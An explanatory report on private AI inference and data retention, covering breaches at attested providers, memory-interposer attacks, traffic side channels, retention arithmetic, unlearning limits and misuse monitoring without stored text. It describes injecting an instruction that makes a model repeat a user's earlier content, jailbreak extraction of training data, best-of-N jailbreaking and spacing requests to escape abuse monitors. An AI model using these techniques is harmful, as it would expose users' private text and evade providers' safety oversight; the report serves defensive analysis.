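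The team also found that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier questions. This is weak evidence that Apple keeps its promise to delete requests, since a node could save every prompt without using it in later answers. Dittmar and colleagues told a conference in June 2026 that Apple had acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

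A phone's attestation check can't detect any of this, because it checks only the node's software, not whether the servers follow Apple's documentation. The phone doesn't check the gateway, which should reject used tokens.

### Tampering while the machine starts

In May 2026 Apple disclosed a path traversal flaw in darwin-init, a program that sets up a Private Cloud Compute node as it boots. A specially written file name could make the program save a file outside the intended folder. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that an attacker could write files with full administrator rights and redirect the node's telemetry to an outside server. Drinor Selmanaj of Sentry Security found the flaw and received $150,000 from Apple.

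An attacker needed "a privileged network position" to exploit the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record. That probably means control of part of the network around the node, which few outsiders have. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10 and doesn't list it as exploited. The telemetry included token counts but no text from prompts or answers, according to ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an automated summary. Apple has fixed the flaw in a later release.

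A phone would probably have accepted a tampered node, because adding a settings file while the software is starting doesn't necessarily change the node's measurement. Apple's other restrictions probably limited the damage. A node runs only code from a signed list, so an attacker who can write files still can't add a program that copies notes.

Phala, a company that rents out protected machines, had a more serious startup problem that spring. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in its management interface to change other customers' machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's own program and may have read the program's decrypted environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys. A customer's app could have detected the change only if the measurement covered the script and the app compared the measurement again after the restart.

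### Protection that was off

In November 2026 Moore's canaries, fake secrets planted in prompts, exposed a breach at Phala. OpenRouter then removed three providers without naming them, but its notice links to Phala's incident report. Miller (2026), one of the volunteers who audit such services, writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently one of the three.

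Phala sells only inference in protected machines, and that protection should have stopped the theft if used properly. But the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which lets programmers skip the protection while they test. The attacker also got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected machines. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases of Phala customers' traffic passing through software left in this mode.

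A user's check had a better chance of catching this failure than any other described here. An app that required a valid attestation from the machine receiving the prompt before sending anything should have stopped. However, most of Phala's traffic came from OpenRouter, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day in the month before it ended on 11 November. An app that uses a gateway normally sends it the prompt and has no direct connection to the protected machine, so the app's developer has to trust the gateway to check the attestation.

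Miller points out that providers using TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one out of three removals is more than their share of traffic would predict. Three cases are far too few to show that such providers are breached more often, but they do show that a provider can advertise hardware protection and fail in much the same way as one without it.

### A flaw inside the protected machine

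An attacker got into NEAR AI, another company that sells attested inference, while its protection was on. Like many providers, NEAR AI runs its models with SGLang, an open-source program. SGLang has an administrative function for updating a model's parameters, and that function can run code contained in the data it receives. Operators are supposed to protect the function with a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI never set one. The only barrier was a proxy, a program that passes outside requests to SGLang, and it should have blocked the attacker's request.

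The proxy also had a flaw, which the attacker used between 6 and 8 November 2026 to get a request through and run malicious code inside the protected machine. The attacker could then observe requests in progress on that server, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users and data, including chat history, from 18 AI agents that ran outside the protected environment, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026).

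The company is right that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment". The attacker's code ran inside that environment, where the journal entry has to be readable. The attestation wouldn't have warned a user's app either, because the machine had started the approved software, which contained the flaw.

People who read the published configuration came close to preventing the breach. Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every software image NEAR AI had released since July. It noted the missing password in August, and in September it noted that only the proxy kept outsiders from SGLang's control functions. It missed the function that could run code and the hole in the proxy. Earlier in 2026, Orca Security had publicly reported two flaws in SGLang that let an attacker run code without logging in, although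 neither is known to be the one used against NEAR AI.

NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced the exposed credentials and reported the problem to SGLang's developers. According to its report, the attacker could have observed confidential requests. An attestation can't show whether the attacker did, because it records which software started but not who read which data.

### A key outside the encryption

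Venice resells access to models on protected machines. In one mode, the user's app encrypts prompts so that "only the TEE can decrypt them", according to Venice's documentation. The app also generates a pair of keys and sends the public one with the prompt, and the protected machine uses that key to encrypt the answer.

That public key travels in a header, a line of data attached to the request but outside the encrypted part. Venice's server rewrites the header on every request. In November 2026, a security researcher known as KTibow showed that a Venice employee, or someone who has broken into the server, can replace the user's key with their own, so that the protected machine encrypts the answer for them instead. They could probably then read the answer, encrypt it again with the user's real key and pass it on without the user noticing.

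For the journal's user, the answer is the summary of a month's entries, so reading it is nearly as bad as reading the prompt. KTibow also pointed out that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat all the previous content. The model would then put the user's own words into an answer that the attacker could decrypt. KTibow showed that the design makes this possible, but did not show that anyone at Venice has done it.

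The user's attestation check would have passed, because the machine was genuine and its software unaltered. The machine could not verify whose key it had received. The app could prevent the swap by putting its key inside the encrypted part of the request. Miller acknowledges that four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

Even a correct design helps only if the app carries out the checks. *venice e2ee*, the documentation for an open-source client, lists several checks that the client doesn't make by default. The client rejects machines in debugging mode, but it verifies the chip's signature only if the developer adds an optional component. It also doesn't compare the software's measurement with an expected value, because Venice hadn't published one. An app with these defaults can't distinguish a harmless program from one that saves every prompt.

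Venice also sells a mode with hardware protection but without this extra layer of encryption. In that mode, prompts reach Venice's server in plain text before they go to the protected machine. Venice discloses this in its documentation, but a customer who sees only the label "TEE" could easily assume that prompts stay encrypted until they reach the protected machine.

### Attacks with a soldering iron

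Attestation also assumes that nobody can interfere with the chip or the memory beside it. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers each showed that someone with access to the server can do so cheaply with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Memory attacked | DDR4, the older type | DDR5, the current type |
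| Access needed | Brief physical access to the server, then control of its software | Physical access and administrator rights on the server |
| What the attacker gains | Data from Intel's SGX; false attestations on AMD's SEV-SNP | Signing keys that make false attestations look genuine |
| Chip makers' reply | Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope | The same; AMD planned no fix |

For *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built a board that passes the server's startup checks because it does nothing while the server starts. When the attacker later flips a switch on the board, it sends the processor's requests to the wrong part of the memory. The attacker can then record encrypted data and put the old version back after the machine has changed it. The processor decrypts the old data as usual because it doesn't check that the data is current.

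*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025), relies on a different shortcut in the memory encryption. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so an observer can recognise repeats without decrypting anything. The team recorded the memory traffic while Intel's signing software ran and used the patterns to recover its secret key. They could then sign any measurement they liked. They also used forged statements to make Nvidia's GPU protection appear to be on when it was off.

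The journal app would accept such a statement because it carries a valid signature from a genuine Intel key. Intel can't revoke that key until it learns that someone has stolen it. The thief doesn't need access to the machine that handles the notes. They could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to vouch for a different machine with no protection. A dishonest provider could do this most easily, since its customers' apps already connect to its servers.

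After WireTap, a related 2025 attack on SGX, Phala said that "trust collapses" once someone extracts the attestation keys. It said its own service was unaffected and announced a move from SGX to Intel's newer TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. TEE.fail also works against that combination. In September 2026 another team presented DDRop, which replays old encrypted data in DDR5 memory and works against TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

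The chip makers' reply that physical attacks are out of scope is reasonable up to a point. Memory that resists someone with a probe is slower and more expensive to build, and these attacks are hard to carry out in a well-guarded data center. But providers advertise this hardware as protection against the machine's owner, who either has the server or chooses who does. If physical attacks are out of scope, the customer is relying on locks and guards as well as encryption.

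Apple's design for the requests it runs in Google's data centres partly addresses this. It uses a hardware ledger and requires evidence from two manufacturers' chips, so a key extracted from a single server bought elsewhere wouldn't be enough to defeat it. An attacker who tampered with a listed server would still be a threat.

### What the traffic gives away

An observer on the network can learn something about a note without breaking into any machine, because encryption in transit doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. Most chatbots send their answers a few words at a time, so the sizes and timings form a detailed pattern.

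In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, measured how much the sizes and timings of encrypted responses reveal. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and mixed them with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They sent the questions to 28 language models and recorded only the sizes and timings. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money laundering conversations.

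For many of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Monitoring a whole network is harder because very few conversations are about the chosen topic. If one conversation is about antidepressants and 10,000 are not, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 100 false alarms for one real case.

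McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated what would happen with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. For 17 of the 28 models, they could set the classifier strictly enough to raise no false alarms and still catch between 5% and 50% of the targets. That might be enough for an observer who wanted a list of people to investigate. The result covers only one topic, money laundering, and a limited test set, so the same figures may not apply to the journal's user and conversations about sleeplessness and sertraline. However, the method isn't specific to money laundering.

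The study didn't specifically test attested services, but attestation doesn't address this leak. A protected machine that streams its answers without disguising them sends the same pattern as an ordinary server. A relay like Apple's doesn't necessarily help either, because the observer can watch the connection between the phone and the relay. The user's check would correctly pass, because the machine is running its software as written.

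Providers can fix much of the problem without new hardware by adding random filler to each piece, sending several words together or mixing in dummy messages. Each method made the attack less accurate in Microsoft's tests, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service added random text of varying length to their streamed responses, Mistral made a similar change, and xAI also introduced protection. A simpler option for a journal app is to receive the whole summary in one piece. The user waits longer for the first word, but an observer sees little more than the total length and the delay.

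### Who still has to be trusted

Even after the app has made every check, at least four groups can undermine the protection. They differ in what they could do and how likely anyone is to notice.

| Who | What they could do | What might expose them |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a rigged chip, or lose a signing key | Evidence from a second manufacturer's chip, if the service requires it |
| Software signer | Approve a release that copies notes | A permanent log entry, if someone examines the release |
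| Code reviewers | Miss a flaw, or never look | Later reviewers, if the code stays public |
| Whoever has physical custody | Attach an interposer, or extract a key | Inspections and hardware records, but not the attestation itself |

The usual objection to attestation is that it only shifts trust to other parties. The journal's user, who once had to trust the journal company and its provider, now also has to trust Intel, Nvidia, a data-centre operator and some volunteers, and has no contract with any of these additional parties. The cases above partly support this objection. A user who ran a check could have caught Phala's bypass mode, and perhaps the startup script, but would have missed all the other failures.

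Attestation still reduces what users have to trust, and it leaves evidence. An administrator could simply copy the note from an ordinary server, but getting it from a properly configured protected machine requires a software flaw, a tampered release or a device attached to the memory. The past year has shown that such attacks are possible, but they take more skill and usually more people than a database query. Attestation helps most against curious or careless staff and least against skilled intruders, who look for software flaws anyway.

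Public evidence has already been useful for checking these services. Anyone can still look up the NEAR AI configuration file without a password and see when teemoon first flagged it. KTibow could examine how Venice's encryption works because the details were public. Buckmaster had nothing comparable to look up when he wanted to know what OpenAI had done with his drafts.

But this kind of evidence protects a note only when someone reads the evidence, and most of it goes unread. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of dstack, which underlies NEAR AI's and Phala's services. The providers breached in the canary campaign learned of the thefts only when researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In Phala's case, a fake password in a prompt revealed the theft, which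 the attestation evidence hadn't shown.

The charge is therefore fair for a service that keeps its code secret or whose customers don't check the attestation. Users of such a service have to trust more companies and get little in return. The charge is much weaker where the code is public, the app refuses to connect to unverified machines, and outsiders are paid to look for flaws. A journal company choosing between two attested providers would learn more by asking who has audited the software and what they found than by asking which chip it runs on.

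## Controlling what is stored and for how long

An attested machine can still write the depression note to disk after summarising it, if its program includes code to do so. Controlled persistence is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to do completely because one request for a summary can leave copies in at least eight places.

| Where the note can remain | Control available | What an outsider can verify |
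|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The server never writes the note to disk and overwrites it after answering | Only what attested, readable code shows |
| The model's cache of processed text | Automatic expiry, or a cache in working memory only | Response times can reveal a cache, but not whether anyone has erased it |
| Application logs | The app records events without their text, and old logs expire | Nothing on an ordinary server |
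| Abuse-monitoring store | ZDR, automatic expiry, or a key that the customer holds | A customer can see requests to use its key, but not what happens to the decrypted text |
| Chat history | The user deletes it or uses a temporary chat | Only that the chat has gone from the screen |
| Assistant memory | The user switches it off or deletes each item | Whether the assistant still uses the item |
| Backups | Automatic expiry, or destroying the key | Nothing on an ordinary server |
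| Model parameters after training | Exclusion from training | Extracting the note proves that it is there, but failing to extract it proves little |

The cache is probably the least familiar of these. It holds the intermediate results for each token, the ones that took up about 1 GB on the phone. Providers save these results because users often resend the same text with a new question, and reusing the results takes less computation than processing the text again. Although the results are numbers rather than words, Luo and colleagues reconstructed prompts from them in *Shadow in the Cache* (2025).

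OpenAI keeps these results, encrypted, on the machines that hold its GPUs for up to 24 hours. Developers who use GPT-5.5 can't restrict the results to working memory. OpenAI's developer documentation lists this storage among the limits on ZDR, so a ZDR customer's prompt can remain stored in processed form for up to a day. Outsiders can sometimes detect a cache, because a prompt whose opening is already stored gets a faster answer. Gu and colleagues used this difference in speed in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) to show that seven providers were sharing caches between customers.

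Whether OpenAI keeps other copies, and for how long, depends largely on which feature the developer calls. By default, OpenAI keeps no log of a recording that an app sends for transcription, but its abuse-monitoring log keeps the text that the app then sends for summarising for up to 30 days. Its Responses interface also stores the answer for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. OpenAI keeps uploaded files until someone deletes them.

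ZDR at the provider does not cover the journal company's own copies. Microsoft tells customers using its version of ZDR to deal separately with application logs, prompt tracing, stored files, chat history and anything saved on the user's side. A developer who switches on tracing to find a bug can easily create the log that the company negotiated with its provider to avoid.

Deleting a chat may not delete what the assistant learned from it. ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so someone who deletes the conversation about sertraline also has to find and delete the memory of the dose. King and Saade add that users often can't tell where these memories are stored or whether their legal rights over personal data cover them. Shared chats are even harder to retract. The Cloud Security Alliance lists Meta, Grok, Anthropic and OpenAI among the services whose chats ended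 up in search engines. It calls these leaks, though in many cases users had pressed a share button without realising it created a public page.

### Adding up the retention periods

Suppose the journal company deletes its logs after 30 days and copies them every night into backups, which it keeps for 35 days. It might tell users that it keeps their data for at most 35 days, since no setting in its system has a higher number. But the last backup to include the note dates from day 30, just before the log entry expires, and that backup lasts another 35 days:

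30 + 35 = 65 days

Retention periods add up when data is copied from one system to another, so a company has to total the periods along each chain of copies and find the longest total. If an analyst exports a backup into a test database and forgets about it, there is no limit on how long the data is kept.

Restoring a backup can also restart the count. If a server fails on day 64 and the company restores the backup from day 30, the note returns to the live logs. A deletion program that counts from the restoration will remove the note on day 94, and the last backup that contains it will expire on day 129. A program that counts from the original date would delete the note at once, so engineers need to store that date with each entry.

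These totals don't include the legal exceptions. OpenAI can extend its 30-day period if the law requires it or if the company considers it reasonably necessary to prevent harm. In 2025, a court order made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations for months.

### Deleting by destroying the key

A company can avoid having to find every backup of a note by encrypting the note before making any copies. To delete the note, the company destroys the key, which makes all the copies unreadable at once, even one on a tape in a warehouse. Boneh and Lipton proposed this in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996).

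For example, the app could hide a dose of 100 by adding a secret random number between 0 and 999, called the key, and keeping the last three digits. If the key is 642, the backup contains 742. Once every copy of the key is gone, no one can recover the dose from 742, because a dose of 50 with the key 692 would give the same result, and any other dose fits some key just as well.

Real systems encrypt a lot of text with one short key, so an attacker could in principle try every key until readable text appeared. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try.

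Business services usually encrypt data with two layers of keys. Data keys encrypt the content, and an upper key encrypts the data keys. OpenAI lets some customers keep the upper key in their own key management service, which has to decrypt a data key before OpenAI's software can read the content. A customer who destroys the upper key therefore makes all the content it protects unreadable, without deleting any files at OpenAI.

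Deleting data by destroying its encryption key fails if a copy of the key survives, for example in a backup of the key store or in the memory of a server that recently used it. It also doesn't remove anything the encryption didn't cover, such as a crash report, a search index or the parameters of a model trained on the data. A company that uses one key for all its users can't delete one person's journal this way without deleting everyone's.

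Amazon's key management service waits 7 to 30 days before it destroys a key, 30 by default, to protect customers from mistakes. Nobody can use the key during that time, but an administrator can cancel the destruction. If the journal company schedules the destruction on day 30 with the default wait, the note remains recoverable until day 60, only five days sooner than under the backup schedule above.

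Users have to trust that the company has destroyed the encryption key unless the only copy is on their own phone. Keeping the only key there protects stored entries, but not entries the server summarizes, because the server has to read them to write the summary and could keep a copy.

### Why a server can't prove that it forgot

A phone that sends a note to a server to be summarised cannot work out from the server's messages whether the note was deleted afterwards. One server could delete the note, while another could send the phone exactly the same messages but also save the note to another disk. A signed certificate of deletion doesn't help, since the second server can sign one too.

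Proofs of erasure exist, but they don't fit a cloud service. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010), a verifier sends a small device enough random data to fill its whole memory. The device must then return a fingerprint that it can compute only by storing all of that data, which leaves no room for the old contents. The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and the device has no way to pass the old contents to another machine, and a data centre meets neither condition.

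Quantum physics offers another exception, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam used this property in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) to let a recipient prove that it had deleted an encrypted message. However, the proof only works if the recipient hasn't decrypted the message, and our server has to decrypt the note.

Evidence of deletion therefore has to come from inside the server. Attestation identifies the program that ran, and a reviewer can read its code to check that it deletes the note and has no other way to save or send it. Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers can also run the cloud software for Apple's stateless nodes in a virtual environment and watch it handle a request. This is weaker evidence than reading the code, because a program could delete a thousand test notes and still save the one that contains a particular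 name.

An ordinary provider that promises to delete notes offers no such evidence. An auditor can confirm that the deletion program exists and ran on a particular day, but can't rule out a copy that nobody showed the auditor.

### Windows Recall and the risks of local storage

Storing everything on the user's device keeps the data away from the provider, but it also puts all of it where a single piece of malware can find it. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of Windows laptops. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, extracts the text and lets the user search for anything they have seen, with all processing done on the laptop. Microsoft estimated that the default 25 GB of storage on a smaller laptop would hold about three months of snapshots.

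The first design stored the extracted text in an ordinary database file in the user's folder. Windows encrypted the disk, but a running computer decrypts it for the logged-in user and the programs they run. Before any customer had the feature, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that malware could copy the file, and Alexander Hagenah released a short program, TotalRecall, that copied and searched it.

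Microsoft postponed Recall and made it opt-in. In the redesign it described that September, Windows encrypts the snapshots and the database and ties the keys to the laptop's security chip. It decrypts the data inside a protected region of memory after the user signs in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. A filter is supposed to skip passwords and card numbers. Microsoft released this version in April 2025.

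When Tom's Hardware tested a preview of Recall in December 2024, the filter failed to stop it from saving a credit card number typed into Notepad and a Social Security number in a loan application. Even if a filter of this kind caught every such number, it would still let Recall save a sentence about the antidepressant sertraline.

In April 2026 Hagenah published a second program, TotalRecall Reloaded, which collects Recall's snapshots after they have been decrypted. Once the user signs in, Recall sends the decrypted snapshots to a less protected Windows process that displays them. Hagenah's program inserts itself into that process without needing administrator rights, waits for the user to open Recall, and collects the snapshots as they arrive. Microsoft replied that this doesn't cross a security boundary.

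Microsoft is right by the usual rules of Windows, which doesn't shield one ordinary program from another run by the same person. Malware with that much access could take its own screenshots, but only from then on. Recall also gives it snapshots from the past three months. Setting Recall to delete snapshots after 30 days reduces how much history is exposed, but the user loses the older snapshots too.

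Screenshots can also capture other people's data. If the journal's user texts a friend about the secret dose, the friend's laptop may keep a picture of the message after both of them have deleted it. In response, the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default in May 2025, using a Windows function for copy-protected films.

### What a model remembers

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while, it sometimes produced training text instead. With $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing people's contact details. OpenAI has since blocked this attack. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues extracted about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim,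 from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same procedure extracted about 4% of the book from GPT-4.1.

A famous novel is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. Most training text leaves no such trace, and there is a simple reason. Morris and colleagues estimate in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that comes to:

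8,000,000,000 × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3,600,000,000 bytes, or 3.6 GB

Developers train such models on tens of thousands of gigabytes of text, so the model can keep only a tiny fraction verbatim.

Repetition has a large effect on which training data a model memorises. Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that models memorise more when they are larger and when a passage appears more often in the training data. King and Saade add that models are more likely to memorise unusual text and text they see late in training. The effect of late training is a problem for companies that adapt a finished model to their own customers' records, because the model sees those records last.

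A journal entry that appeared only once in a model's training data probably couldn't be extracted from the model. But the journal app sends the whole month's entries with every request. If the user asks for a summary each evening, an entry from the first of the month could appear in 30 prompts. If the provider trained a model on those prompts without removing duplicates, the training data would include that entry 30 times.

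Developers can limit memorisation during training with differential privacy, a method that caps how much any one example can change the parameters and then adds random noise. In 2025, Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, and detected no memorised passages in its tests. However, VaultGemma performed only about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens separately, so it is weaker for information that appears in many of them.

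### Whether unlearning removes it

Removing a note after training is much harder. The certain way is to retrain the model without it, which for the largest models means repeating a very expensive run for one person's deletion request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposes a cheaper method. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers, so a deletion means retraining only the model that saw the note. This works for simple classifiers, but large language models need to learn from all the data together, so developers don't build them this way.

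Most methods for language models are approximate. Typically, the developer trains the finished model to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities. The model then stops producing the unwanted text when asked, but two studies suggest that the information often remains in the parameters.

Zhang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their parameters to 4 bits, as people do to fit a model on a laptop. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after it. Rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning changes the parameters only slightly. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding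 to the nearest quarter turns both values into 0.5.

Deeb and Roger tested for hidden knowledge in another way in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). After unlearning, they retrained the models on some of the removed facts and tested them on the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of retraining. Since the retraining didn't supply those answers, they must have remained in the parameters after unlearning.

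Both attacks need access to the parameters, which the public doesn't have for models such as ChatGPT. For those models, unlearning combined with a filter on the answers may keep strangers from extracting the note, but the provider shouldn't claim to have deleted it. A company that expects deletion requests is better off keeping personal text in a database and having the model look it up when needed. Deleting the database entry then actually removes the text from the database, though copies may remain elsewhere.

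### Looking for misuse without keeping the text

A provider that doesn't store prompts can't detect an attack that is recognizable only from several of them together. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from a system administrator, but together they may be preparation for a break-in.

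This was Anthropic's reason for changing its terms in June 2026, which led Nvidia and others to restrict their use of its models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires customers who previously had zero data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they want the most capable models. The storage is meant to catch attacks such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A small group of approved reviewers may read conversations that automated systems flag, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

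Many banks and hospitals couldn't accept another company holding their records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative the company offered them in September. The customer keeps the prompts, answers and encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of the text for signs of cyberattacks, stolen passwords and work on biological weapons.

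OpenAI had previewed its own scheme, Private Safety Processing, in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a way to look for patterns across conversations without giving up zero data retention (ZDR). By November, the developer documentation required customers who use Private Safety Processing with ZDR to set up storage they control.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
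|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic, or the cloud company that resells its models | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer |
| Whose software analyses it | Anthropic's | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| When the provider's staff may read it | Mainly when the software flags it | Never as part of the review, if the customer chooses fully automated review | When the customer shares it, or when a scanner flags an image as possible child sexual abuse |
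| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |

Holding the key gives the customer only limited control. The provider's software can't search encrypted text for an attack, so it has to read the text in decrypted form. The customer can see when the software requested the key and can withdraw access later, but until then must trust the software to do nothing else with the text. MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* objects that companies store the data themselves, but Anthropic "still reads it". Anthropic's machines do read the data, but its employees don't necessarily.

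People who worry about privacy also ask how a customer could check any of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that its staff never see the text. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper, but a description of the system isn't evidence that it is running. Attestation could provide some evidence if the analysis ran in a protected machine with published software. OpenAI markets Private Safety Processing together with Private Inference, an attested service it is still testing, according to 凤凰网.

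OpenAI now reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then store their prompts in encrypted logs that staff can't read unless the law requires it. It can instead keep the prompts that its classifiers flag and let staff review them, if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

The safety objections concern what the provider can no longer see. In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic called its 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", and expected to lose business over it. An alert containing only a category and a severity doesn't let OpenAI's investigators judge whether it is a false alarm or study how a new attack works. Anthropic's later scheme sends flags to the customer, which helps if a thief has stolen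 the customer's password but much less if the customer is planning the attack.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of its rolling window, so outsiders can't judge how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape notice. Anthropic also hasn't explained why it needed 30 days rather than 10 or 60. Without published detection rates for different storage periods, it is hard to tell how much safety each extra day adds.

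The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observes that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. The companies disagree about how much of the original text has to be available, and to whom. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that the difficult part is verifying it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because a customer who thinks OpenAI has cut it off by mistake may have to hand over the text that the system was built to keep from OpenAI.

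Neither scheme is available to ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscribers. The journal's user could benefit only if the journal company signed up, and even then might not gain much. Under plain ZDR, neither company has to keep the prompt once the summary is done. Under the new schemes, a copy goes into the journal company's cloud account. A court can demand that copy, and its backups have to be counted when working out how long the data is kept. If the software flags an entry, the person who reviews it will probably work for the journal company.

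## How users and researchers can test a claim

Tests can disprove a claim about data protection more easily than they can prove one. If a note that mentions sertraline appears in even one request to a server, the claim that notes never leave the phone is false. If the note is absent from a hundred requests, the app could still send it next week. The tests in this table start with one that anyone can do in a few minutes and end with one for specialists.

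| Test | Skill needed | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the app offline | None | The feature needs the internet, though perhaps not for the text | Whether the app uses a server when it can |
| Capture the traffic | Some knowledge of networks | The text reached a server | Other versions, other days and anything the tester couldn't decrypt |
| Plant canaries | Programming | A person or a program read the prompt | Copying that sets off no alarm |
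| Rebuild the app from its source | Software development | The released app differs from the published source, often for harmless reasons | What the source does, and what happens on the server |
| Check attestation records | Security expertise | The machine can't prove that it runs approved software | Flaws in that software, and stolen chip keys |

### Switching off the network

Users can test whether the journal app can summarise on the phone. They first open it once online so that it can download what it needs. They then switch on flight mode, make sure Wi-Fi is off too, write a new entry and ask for a summary. The entry has to be new because the app may have saved the summary of an old one.

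If a summary appears while the phone is offline, the phone can do the work itself. But the app may use a small local model offline and a larger one on a server the rest of the time. A noticeably better summary once the phone is back online suggests that it does. The app can also save the entry and upload it later.

If an app produces no summary in flight mode, it may need the network only to check the user's subscription, so testing each feature separately helps. If the app opens and transcribes speech but can't summarise it, it probably sends the text to a server to be summarised.

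iPhones offer another simple check. The App Privacy Report, in the privacy settings, lists the internet domains that each app has contacted over the past seven days. If an advertising company is on the list, the user has a good reason to ask the maker what the app sends there. The absence of an AI provider proves little, because the app may send the text to its maker's own server, which then forwards it.

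### Capturing the traffic

To see what an app sends, a tester routes the phone's traffic through a proxy on a laptop. Encryption would normally stop the proxy from reading the traffic, so the tester installs the proxy's certificate on the phone. The app then accepts the proxy as the company's server, and the proxy can decrypt each request, record it and pass it on.

Next the tester writes a phrase that occurs nowhere else, such as "Brandt's purple walrus", and searches the recording for it. Apps often compress or encode text, so a plain search can miss the phrase. To check whether the search works, the tester can first send the phrase through the app's feedback form. If the search can't find it there, a clean result elsewhere is not evidence that the phrase wasn't sent.

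Many apps won't connect through a proxy. Some accept only certificates chosen by their developer (certificate pinning), and since Android 7, apps don't accept user-installed certificates unless the developer allows them. Both measures protect people from real eavesdroppers, so a failed connection isn't a sign that the company is hiding something. Researchers can often bypass these measures by modifying the app or the phone, but that takes much more skill.

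Even traffic that the tester can't decrypt has a size. A minute of speech, compressed to 32,000 bits per second, comes to:

32,000 bits × 60 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte = 240,000 bytes

The amount of data an app uploads is fairly good evidence of whether it is sending recordings, but poor evidence of whether it is sending text. A minute of dictation might produce a transcript of 150 words, or about 900 bytes. If the app sends only 2,000 bytes after each minute of dictation, it isn't uploading the audio at that moment, but it could easily be uploading the transcript.

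### Comparing privacy labels with the traffic

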